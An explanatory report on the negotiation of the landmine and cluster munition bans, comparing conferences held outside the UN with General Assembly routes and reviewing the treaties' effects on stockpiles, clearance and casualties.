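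Only states that supported this entry declaration could vote in Oslo. Other states, the UN, the ICRC and the campaigners could attend as observers. But the requirement did not exclude every state with doubts. The United States was not among the 97 states that endorsed the declaration in June, but it took part fully in September, so it presumably endorsed it in between. It then asked for exceptions that most of the other signatories considered incompatible with a ban.

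### Why the American proposals failed

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, chaired by Jacob Selebi of South Africa. Velin counted 90 states with full rights and 32 observers, including Russia and India. Norway had taken the conference's voting rules, including the two-thirds rule, from the Geneva conference of the 1970s.

The United States had announced only two weeks earlier that it would join the talks. It asked for:

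- an exception for Korea, where American and South Korean troops relied on mines along the border with the North;
- permission to keep a system that scatters antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them;
- a long transition period, or a right to leave the treaty if attacked.

On 17 September, President Clinton explained why the United States would not sign the landmine treaty. He said that 37,000 American troops in Korea faced a North Korean army of one million only 27 miles from Seoul. No civilians lived in the mined border zone, he argued, so those mines were not part of the humanitarian problem. He also complained that the treaty banned the American anti-tank system while allowing other countries' systems.

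The last complaint had some basis. The treaty permits anti-tank mines fitted with a device that explodes if someone tampers with the mine, and several European armies had such mines. The American system used separate antipersonnel mines for the same purpose. The US delegation suggested that a mine "near" an anti-tank mine could count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator dismissed this as relabelling. Nobody could say how near the mine had to be, and the separate mines could still kill a passer-by who never touched the anti-tank mine.

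Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American requests, and Japan also wanted a grace period, but most other delegations were unwilling to make these concessions. African states made up about a third of the participants, and several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The African states were united against exceptions. With 90 states voting, 31 could block any change that needed a two-thirds majority, so the Americans could not win without African support. The two-thirds rule removed the veto, and it also made the existing draft hard to weaken.

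Delegates also had reason to refuse because, according to Velin, many thought that China and Russia would not sign a clear ban in the foreseeable future, even if the conference weakened the text for the United States. Weakening the treaty might therefore have gained one important country while giving up the treaty's main rule. The Canadian prime minister telephoned Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the ban's strongest supporters condemned the idea, and Maslen and Herby report that the United States did not think the deferral under discussion was enough to let it join early.

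The Americans withdrew from the negotiation on the last working day, when they knew they would lose a vote. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without holding any votes. Selebi, the chair, and the diplomats assisting him had judged where the majority stood on each point. This was quick, but it depended on delegates trusting their judgment.

Russia, an observer in Oslo, said the treaty ignored the "legitimate interests" of states that had not fully taken part. A senior diplomat complained to Velin that the loose verification rules discouraged Russia, China and India from joining. Stricter inspections seem unlikely to have attracted them, since none of the three was willing to give up its mines in 1997.

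### What the Mine Ban Treaty requires

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years of the treaty taking effect for them and clear their mined land within ten. The other parties can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. States may keep a small number of mines to train deminers, which several delegations took to mean one or two thousand. Parties that can afford it must help others with clearance and with the care of survivors.

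Each party also reports on its stockpiles, minefields and progress within 180 days, then every year. No state may make reservations, which are declarations that exempt it from parts of a treaty. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, a compromise that Austria had originally proposed. The ICRC suggested that a much lower number would be enough, since the Geneva Conventions had needed only two, but some governments wanted more than 40 because they did not want to give up a weapon while most other states kept it. More than 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. According to the ICRC, this was the first time states had used humanitarian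 law to completely ban a weapon already in widespread use.

### Cluster munitions in the CCW

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. In 2003, the CCW's members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it had no specific rules for cluster munitions. In 2005, they failed to agree on a protocol for anti-vehicle mines, and some delegates began to fear for the CCW's future.

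Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made cluster munitions much harder to ignore. Israeli forces fired very large numbers of them in the last days before the ceasefire, shortly before the harvest. By April 2007, clearance teams had found and destroyed more than 144,000 unexploded submunitions. In the two years after the war, submunitions killed or injured 215 civilians in southern Lebanon, according to Borrie.

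CCW delegates met in Geneva about two weeks after the ceasefire, and few mentioned Lebanon in their opening statements. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance operation in Lebanon, then took a few days away to brief delegates over lunch. The photographs he showed of submunitions in trees, houses and village centres did more to change minds than the formal debate. New Zealand and several other governments, which had been thinking about improving the weapons' reliability, began to consider a treaty in whatever forum would produce one.

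In November 2006, the CCW's review conference considered a proposal from six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed any mandate specific to these weapons. Britain drafted an alternative with those three and China, France, India and Pakistan. It called for experts to meet once more to discuss how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, with particular attention to cluster munitions. The conference adopted the British text. Sweden had meanwhile gathered 25 states behind a declaration calling for a ban on cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards.

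Norway had stayed out of the six-state proposal because it did not want to commit to a CCW process. On the second-to-last day of the conference, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host a meeting to begin work on a ban. The plan had been an open secret in Geneva for months. An American delegate said Washington was "disappointed" and that leaving the CCW would damage it. The British ambassador later complained of having "the rug pulled from beneath us" after putting together a deal in less than five days.

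The British had worked hard for that deal, but it only provided for more discussion. The six states' failure also helped Norway. Governments that still believed in the CCW in October could see by mid-November that it would not produce a ban soon, and Norway could invite the 25 countries on Sweden's list.

### A deliberately vague promise

Norway had hoped for about 30 governments at its meeting on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 came. It seems not to have formally invited the United States, but it wanted Britain there because other NATO members would then find it easier to attend. Britain had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq. The British foreign secretary accepted by letter, writing that the meeting should not create a "parallel track" to the CCW, with "not" and "parallel" underlined by hand.

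Norway wanted the participants to promise a treaty by the end of 2008, so it needed wording that both Britain and Mexico could accept. The agreed wording was a ban on "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which a state could read as covering all cluster munitions or only the older and less reliable ones. Germany wanted a definition straight away, but the Norwegian chair declined to open that debate. On the last morning, no one knew how many states would accept the Oslo Declaration. Forty-six endorsed it, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

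The vagueness worked because the declaration also set a deadline and listed further meetings. Governments that disagreed about the goal had committed themselves to settling the matter within 22 months, and they would have been embarrassed to walk out once the talks turned against them. In Brussels in 1997, by contrast, states had signed up to a comprehensive ban, so they had less to argue about afterwards.

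Campaigners also disagreed about whether to seek a ban on all cluster munitions. Some members of the Cluster Munition Coalition, their umbrella group, wanted one, but Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to target the inaccurate and unreliable ones, because they thought governments would find that more persuasive. The coalition began to call openly for a treaty "banning cluster munitions" only after the Oslo meeting. Its leaders described this as an update to avoid seeming to raise their demands.

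Survivors had been almost absent from the CCW talks. On the eve of the Oslo conference, Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer, described at a public forum how he had lost both hands and both feet to an American submunition in 2000. At the conference, Norwegian People's Aid showed delegates a short film of a Lebanese field littered with unexploded M-85s. The M-85 was a newer submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, and Britain, which had the same type in its arsenal, considered it acceptable.

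### Lima, Vienna and Wellington

After the Oslo meeting, the core group settled at seven members: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Sweden and Switzerland, which both wanted to keep their own cluster munitions, had been close to the group but drifted away. Borrie describes the seven as a kind of steering committee that kept the meetings on schedule and defended the humanitarian aim, while each government argued for its own position on definitions and other details.

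The group presented a first discussion text in Lima in May 2007 and revised it after each meeting. As in the Ottawa Process, it was a single text with no bracketed alternatives. The number of states roughly doubled between Lima and the next full meeting, in Vienna in December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries, and some, like Laos, had unexploded submunitions on their land. Norway paid for delegates from poorer states to attend, and the UN Development Programme handled the arrangements. Affected countries also had a separate conference in Belgrade.

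The newcomers changed the balance of the talks. Most of the Western governments in Oslo had expected to give up older weapons and keep newer ones with self-destruct mechanisms. The newcomers cared more about what the weapons did to civilians than about their military value, and they began to ask owners to prove that any type they wanted to keep was acceptable. The obvious test case was the M-85, which had a self-destruct mechanism. A Norwegian study released at the Vienna meeting found that about one in ten had failed to explode in Lebanon, although tests by manufacturers and armies had suggested a rate closer to one in a hundred.

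By the Wellington meeting in February 2008, a group of mostly Western states that called themselves "like-minded" wanted exemptions for certain weapons, a transition period and protection for joint operations with allies. The core group attached these requests in a separate compendium instead of adding them to its draft, so those governments could endorse the Wellington Declaration without dropping their requests. Endorsing it admitted them to the Dublin negotiation, where they would need broad support to change the draft.

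In the short term, the Oslo Process seems to have prompted the CCW's most serious effort on cluster munitions up to that point. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to join the process, but during 2007 they became more willing to negotiate on cluster munitions in Geneva, and that November the CCW's member states agreed a negotiating mandate. Norway's critics had predicted that an outside process would weaken the CCW.

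### Dublin and the allies' problem

Three disputes dominated the Dublin conference in May 2008. The first was over which weapons counted as cluster munitions. The delegates banned nearly all weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, including the M-85. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy and deactivate itself. Germany and a few other states already had weapons that met these conditions. The second dispute was over whether states could keep using banned weapons during a transition period, and the conference decided they could not.

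The third concerned joint operations. Both treaties forbid parties to assist anyone in a banned activity. The United States was not going to join the new treaty, and its allies often serve under shared command with American forces. If a Canadian or British officer helped plan an operation in which American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs, that officer might have committed a crime.

The Mine Ban Treaty has no article on joint operations with countries outside the treaty. When Canada ratified it, it declared that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a country that used mines would not count as assistance. For cluster munitions, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and others wanted the treaty itself to protect countries that took part in joint operations. American officials did not attend the negotiations in Dublin, but they warned allies that the draft could make such operations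 illegal. Many other states and nearly all the campaigners feared a loophole that would let a party benefit from weapons it had renounced.

A Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener, led the consultations on this point, which produced Article 21. Its first two paragraphs require parties to encourage other states to join and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third allows parties and their soldiers to cooperate militarily with non-parties that might use these weapons. Under the fourth, a party still may not acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, and it may not expressly request their use when it alone controls which munitions are used.

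The last condition is narrow, so a commander who calls for air support and leaves the choice of bomb to an American pilot does not appear to breach it. Article 21 also does not specify whether a non-party may store cluster munitions on a party's territory or carry them across it, and parties have read the treaty differently on this. Campaigners considered the article the worst part of the convention, but without it several NATO members would probably have stayed out, and their stockpiles were a large part of what the treaty could remove.

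On 28 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the types its diplomats had been defending. The delegates agreed on the text the same day. As in 1997, the chair never called a vote. Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher writing for Just Security (2023), argues that the possibility of a vote kept the text strong. Judging by Article 21, though, the majority still made concessions when it badly wanted particular states to join.

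The Convention on Cluster Munitions sets deadlines similar to the Mine Ban Treaty's for destroying stockpiles and clearing contaminated land, and it imposes stronger duties towards survivors. Each party must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to cluster munition victims in areas under its control, and help them take part in social and economic life.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
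|---|---|---|
| Process launched | October 1996 | November 2006 |
| Entry declaration for the final talks | Brussels, June 1997 | Wellington, February 2008 |
| States with full rights at the final talks | 90 | 107 |
| Text adopted | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Deadline for destroying stockpiles | 4 years | 8 years, with extensions of up to 4 |
| Deadline for clearing land | 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 | 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 |
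| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

### The rival draft of 2011

The CCW's members kept negotiating over cluster munitions after the Dublin treaty was finished, and by their review conference in November 2011 they had a draft protocol. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but let states keep newer ones that met certain technical standards. States could also have used many newer ones that did not meet them for a transition period of up to 12 years.

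The United States supported the draft, and Russia, China and India were willing to work with it. Its defenders pointed out that these countries and others outside the 2008 convention held most of the world's cluster munitions. They argued that placing some limits on these countries would protect more civilians than a complete ban that the countries ignored. The United States said that the protocol would immediately prohibit a large part of its own stockpile.

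Norway, Austria, Mexico and many other parties to the new convention disagreed, as did the ICRC and the Cluster Munition Coalition. Most weapons from before 1980 were near the end of their useful lives anyway. The protocol would also have given explicit legal approval to weapons that more than a hundred states had just agreed to ban, including types that had left thousands of duds in Lebanon. The critics could think of no earlier case in which states had followed a humanitarian law treaty with a weaker one on the same weapon.

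Who was right depends on whether the large military powers would have destroyed weapons under the protocol that they would otherwise have kept, which is hard to know. On the last day, about 50 states declared that the draft did not have consensus, and the talks ended without a protocol. Supporters of the ban had blocked the weaker protocol with the same consensus rule that owners of cluster munitions had used five years earlier, in 2006, to keep a ban out of the CCW. States outside the 2008 convention still had no treaty rules written specifically for cluster munitions.

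## How does a conference called by the UN General Assembly compare?

Canada and Norway took their negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because a single state could block them there. They could have stayed inside the UN by going to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and a majority can start treaty negotiations even if the most powerful members object.

Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can't impose a treaty on any state, but it can get around a deadlock by calling a conference whose rules allow voting, or by taking over a finished text that a consensus body has failed to adopt.

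In 1996, the General Assembly itself adopted the nuclear test ban treaty after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia brought the text to New York, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Although outvoted, India can still keep the treaty from entering into force, because it is one of the states that must ratify it first.

### Rome, 1998

The Rome conference created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The International Law Commission had finished a draft statute for the court in 1994, and the Assembly set up a preparatory committee in December 1995. When 160 states met in Rome on 15 June 1998, they had a text of 116 articles, with some 1,400 passages in square brackets because they were not yet agreed.

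After five weeks of talks, the hardest questions were still open. On the last night, Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian who chaired the Committee of the Whole, issued a complete text that he and a small group of colleagues had put together. India wanted to add nuclear weapons to the list of banned weapons and remove the Security Council's role. The United States wanted to bar the court from trying citizens of a state outside the treaty without that state's consent. Norway moved that the committee take no action on either proposal, and won by 114 votes to 16 on India's and 113 to 17 on the United States'.

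The conference then adopted the Rome Statute on 17 July by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The UN did not record how each state voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against. The statute entered into force in July 2002 and has about 120 parties.

The landmine conference in Oslo, held outside the UN, had rejected American requests ten months earlier. The voting rule seems to have mattered more than the venue, since a large majority in Rome could also refuse to weaken its text for one important country.

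### An arms treaty that three states blocked for five days

The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for exporting conventional weapons, from warships to rifles. The Assembly began work on it in 2006 but decided in 2009, because the United States insisted, that the negotiating conference would work by consensus. It met in July 2012 and ran out of time when the United States asked for longer to consider the text. The Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, again under the consensus rule, but asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it was over.

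On 28 March, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text, and the president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus. Five days later, Costa Rica put the same text before the Assembly. The UN meeting record, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* (2013), gives the vote as 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against.

Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to foreign occupiers, and North Korea objected to exporters judging an importer's human rights record. Syria, then fighting a civil war, said the text let other governments arm rebels. Several states that abstained, including Cuba and Indonesia, thought the treaty favoured exporting countries.

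The vote saved the treaty, but negotiators had already made concessions to try to reach consensus. For example, the main list of weapons leaves out ammunition, which has a separate article with lighter duties. A conference that could vote from the start might have written a stronger text, but the United States might have stayed away.

Nicaragua's delegate warned that adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by vote would lose the chance of universal membership. China, Russia and India abstained in the 2013 vote. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not joined. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but renounced its signature in 2019.

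### The nuclear weapons ban, 2017

The nuclear ban began much like the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then failed to reach consensus at their 2015 review conference. According to Human Rights Watch, 138 states voted in the Assembly that year to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a ban.

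On 27 October 2016, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, then approved a mandate for talks on a nuclear ban by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Reif (2016) reported in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* that the major nuclear-armed powers had pressed states to oppose it. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

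The mandate settled most of the procedure in a few lines, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016). The conference would meet in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. It would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow voting, and civil society could take part. Its task was to write a binding treaty banning nuclear weapons, as a step towards eliminating them.

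No state had to endorse that aim to take part, but the wording had much the same effect as an entry declaration. All the nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away. South Africa's delegate spoke of "incredible" pressure not to attend. Delegates exchanged views at the March session and negotiated the text at the second.

The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the conference. On the last day, its delegate objected to the text and asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. She said the treaty conflicted with her country's NATO commitments, lacked adequate verification and undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, cited the two-thirds rule, and the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining.

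The Dutch objection would have ended the negotiation under the consensus rule, but even a determined opposition would probably have lost under the two-thirds rule. If all 38 states that had opposed the mandate in committee had come and voted with the Netherlands, the 122 states in favour would still have had 76 per cent of the vote. The boycott probably affected the treaty's content more than its adoption, because no state with nuclear weapons was there to ask for exceptions.

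The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. Despite its UN origin, the nuclear-armed states and their allies dismissed it as irrelevant and possibly dangerous (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*).

### Two treaties on cybercrime

In each of these cases, the Assembly's majority wanted a treaty that did not yet exist. On cybercrime, the Assembly started a second treaty when one already existed. The Council of Europe, working outside the UN under its own procedures, had decided in 1997 to negotiate a convention and opened it for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, according to its *Milestones*.

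Parties to the Budapest Convention must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, empower their police to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigators. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part in the negotiations. Any other state outside the Council of Europe can join only if the existing parties agree to invite it, as the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) explains.

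Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, because it believed that one article infringed its sovereignty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia circulated a rival draft at the UN in 2017 and persuaded the Assembly to start a negotiation in December 2019. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union's members voted against. Any government that can win a majority in the Assembly can start a negotiation there, including Russia, which many supporters of humanitarian treaties regard as their main opponent.

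The losing side joined the talks anyway and changed their direction. Russia had wanted to outlaw "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities". The final text instead mostly covers offences such as hacking, fraud and child abuse material, and much of it follows the Budapest Convention. The negotiating committee could decide by a two-thirds vote. When Iran tried to delete a human rights safeguard in August 2024, the committee refused by 102 votes to 23. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

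As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention and three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States has not signed. The depositary's record (United Nations, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*) lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam as the three parties. All three made reservations, and Qatar's exclude three whole articles, which it says conflict with Islamic law and national values.

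The Budapest Convention has 84 parties, and 13 more countries have signed it or been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. It had about 65 when the Assembly voted in 2019, so it kept growing despite the competing negotiation. Kazakhstan and Seychelles have joined since July 2026. Far fewer states have joined its newest protocol, on faster access to electronic evidence. By July 2026, four years after the protocol opened for signature, 52 states had signed it and three had ratified it.

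States can join both conventions. Australia, Britain and Canada belong to the Budapest Convention and have signed the UN one. The UN treaty would add little to cooperation between two Budapest parties, such as France and Brazil, but it would add legal channels to China and Russia, which are outside the Budapest Convention. Many human rights groups worry about cooperation with governments like these. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*, a report on the signing ceremony, warned that the convention could enable surveillance and the repression of critics abroad.

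The competition also continues. In January 2027, governments will meet to consider a protocol that would add new crimes to the UN convention, which isn't yet in force. Russia's proposal revives offences of extremism and public disorder, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). China wants to outlaw using AI to deliberately spread false information. The European Union, Britain, New Zealand and Norway want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone drafts a new offence.

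### Speed and cost

Neither route is reliably faster.

| Treaty | Route | Process began | Text adopted | Final vote (for–against–abstaining) | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | outside conference | October 1996 | September 1997 | none | March 1999 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | outside conference | November 2006 | May 2008 | none | August 2010 |
| Budapest Convention | Council of Europe | 1997 | November 2001 | none at a conference | July 2004 |
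| Rome Statute | General Assembly | December 1995 | July 1998 | 120–7–21 | July 2002 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | General Assembly | December 2006 | April 2013 | 154–3–23 | December 2014 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | General Assembly | December 2016 | July 2017 | 122–1–1 | January 2021 |
| UN cybercrime convention | General Assembly | December 2019 | December 2024 | none | not yet |

The quickest negotiation in the table, the nuclear ban, and the slowest, the Arms Trade Treaty, were both held through the General Assembly. Delegates negotiating the nuclear ban could decide by vote, had a fixed end date and mostly agreed on the aim. The Arms Trade Treaty required consensus, and several delegations did not want the treaty. Counting from the start dates in the table makes the nuclear ban look somewhat quicker than it was, because its supporters had been preparing since 2013.

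The Assembly route is cheaper for the governments leading a process. The UN provides rooms, interpreters and documents, and all members share the cost through its budget. Ireland had to pay for the conference it hosted, and Norway paid for many delegates' travel during the cluster munitions talks. Most countries also keep diplomats in New York, so a small state can follow negotiations there without flying anyone to Lima or Wellington.

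Shared funding also lets opponents resist a conference through the budget. In December 2016, UN records show, the Assembly postponed its vote on the mandate for the nuclear weapons conference. According to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the United States objected in the budget committee to funding the conference, then withdrew the objection under pressure from other states.

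### Who attends and who controls the text

The host of an outside conference decides whom to invite and can require states to endorse a declaration before they take part. A General Assembly conference is open to every UN member, whatever its intentions. Iran and Syria had the same right as Costa Rica to take part in the arms trade talks. Openness matters less when the conference can decide by vote, because opponents can then argue and delay but cannot block the result.

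Deciding who can attend can also mean deciding which governments count as states. The nuclear conference gave Palestine full rights, including a vote, although it is only an observer at the UN. An outside host has to make such decisions itself and takes the blame for them.

The larger difference is who controls the text. Austria wrote and rewrote the landmine treaty largely by itself. In the Assembly, sponsors need a majority for the mandate, and any member can propose amendments to it. The conference then elects its own president, who may not share the sponsors' views. A UN conference can still work from one person's text, as it did with Kirsch's package in Rome, and the nuclear talks had an informal core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. But a treaty can also move far from its sponsor's draft, as Russia found with the cybercrime convention.

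### Campaigners and experts

Campaigners are generally more closely involved in drafting at conferences outside the UN. According to Human Rights Watch, they had nearly the same standing as states in the cluster munitions talks, except that they could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty. At the UN nuclear conference, they could speak in the open sessions, but delegates excluded them and the International Committee of the Red Cross from the closed meetings that finished the text. Human Rights Watch is itself a campaigner and has an interest in access, but its account of who attended is specific and easy to check.

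UN practice on involving outside groups varies a good deal. More than 200 non-governmental organisations followed the Rome conference, and many lent legal experts to small delegations. By contrast, Anjum and Abdalla report that talks on how outsiders may attend future meetings of the UN cybercrime convention's members failed in January 2026, and that the rules were still unsettled in November. Some proposals would restrict what outside groups may say about particular countries, which would make it hard for them to report abuses.

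### Legitimacy

Some governments consider a treaty more legitimate if it comes from the UN. Human Rights Watch disputes this by comparing memberships. In October 2022, the Mine Ban Treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 parties, while the UN-serviced Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had 126. The comparison shows that a treaty made outside the UN can still attract many parties. But it can't separate the effect of the venue from that of the subject, and giving up landmines is easier for most countries than accepting an international court.

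An Assembly vote also puts every government on record. After the 154 to 3 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty, nobody could plausibly call it a small group's project, a criticism that could be made of the Budapest Convention, which was written mainly by Europeans and admits new members by invitation. When the UN cybercrime convention was signed in Hanoi, states repeatedly praised it for leaving no country behind.

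### Where the Assembly route is better

The Assembly is the better choice when a finished text already exists and only a few states are blocking it. A host outside the UN would have needed months to call a new conference on the arms trade, and some of the 154 states that voted for the treaty in the Assembly might not have come.

A conference called by the General Assembly also suits treaties that need members from every region, including governments that distrust one another. A treaty on electronic evidence, for example, does little for an investigator if the country where the evidence is stored has not joined, whereas a landmine ban helps people in the countries that join even if their neighbours stay out. Such a conference also suits treaties that give work to UN bodies. The Rome Statute lets the Security Council refer cases to the court, and states could hardly have settled that without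 the Council's members taking part in the negotiations.

Finally, the Assembly helps states that have the votes but no rich sponsor. They still need to secure a mandate that allows voting before the negotiation starts. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty accepted a consensus rule in 2009 to bring in the United States, and three other countries used that rule to block the treaty's adoption at the 2013 conference. The Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, but none has yet called a treaty conference.

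## Did the landmine and cluster munition treaties change what states do?

Governments that joined the two bans have mostly kept their promises. They have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines and 1.49 million cluster munitions, and nobody has confirmed a case of a party using cluster munitions. The treaties have had less effect on countries outside them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries near Russia left the mine treaty.

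Most of the evidence comes from campaigners. Landmine Monitor (2025) and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) are annual reports by the coalitions that pushed for the treaties, and the latest editions came out in November and September 2026, respectively. The coalitions want the bans to look successful, but they also want governments and donors to worry, so it isn't obvious which way their interests would bias the figures.

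### Members and stockpiles

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| States that have left | 5 | 1 |
| States that have destroyed all declared stocks | 94 | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions |
| Parties that have cleared all known contaminated land | 32 | 11 |
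| Parties found to have used the weapon in 2025–26 | Ukraine | none confirmed |

The Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties in 2022. Since then, the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined and five states have left, leaving the total of 162 reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Vanuatu joined that September. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 124 member countries, but 12 of those have signed without ratifying.

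No party to the cluster munitions treaty has any declared stocks left to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Cluster Munition Monitor. Six parties keep live munitions for training and research. Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions. Only about half of the parties regularly file the required annual reports.

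The record on mines is a little worse. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but Landmine Monitor found that both still had mines in late 2025. In 2024 Greece began sending its mines to Croatia to be destroyed, but the work paused the next year. Some governments have also kept large numbers of mines under the exception for training. Bangladesh and Finland were each keeping more than 12,000, far above the one or two thousand that delegates had in mind in 1997.

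### Clearing the land

In 1999, 99 states had land contaminated by antipersonnel mines, and by 2024 the number was 57, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Croatia became the latest to finish, in March 2026. A newer figure of at least 65, in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), includes places where mines are only suspected, so it does not show that contamination has spread to eight more countries. (MAG is a demining charity.)

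The countries that have not finished clearance have made slow progress. In 2014 the treaty's parties set a goal of finishing all clearance by 2025. Only five countries finished between then and late 2025, and 26 of the 32 with deadlines still running had been at work for 20 years or more.

Parties declared about 1,115 square kilometres of land safe in 2024, but most of it was not physically cleared. Eighty per cent was released through non-technical survey, in which teams study records and interview residents to establish that suspected land has no mines. These surveys are useful to farmers, but they are much quicker than digging. Deminers physically cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

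Clearance of cluster munitions sped up in 2025. Parties released 114 square kilometres of land, 15 per cent more than in 2024, and destroyed 64,898 leftover submunitions and other remnants. No party completed its clearance that year.

### Casualties

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 whose fate is unknown. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999, when the landmine treaty took effect, to about nine a day in 2013, but have since risen to 19.

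These totals follow the course of wars more closely than the treaty's progress. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, had 1,891 and 1,602 casualties in 2025, together just over half of the world total. Syria's number rose by more than 50 per cent, partly because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

The totals also include victims of unexploded shells, anti-vehicle mines and improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves. Improvised mines caused the most casualties in 2024, with 2,077. The treaty bans them too, but armed groups cannot join it. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties that year, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. That rise is harder to discount, because the treaty was meant to remove these mines from arsenals.

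Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 in 2024. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) reports that this was the second-highest annual total on record. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is party to the convention, caused 946 casualties, and old submunitions caused the rest.

### Use and production

The 2026 edition of the landmine report found new use of antipersonnel mines by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Only Ukraine is a party to the landmine treaty. Armed groups laid mines in 12 countries, 10 of them parties. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow party, of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Researchers later found evidence of new mines there but could not establish who had laid them.

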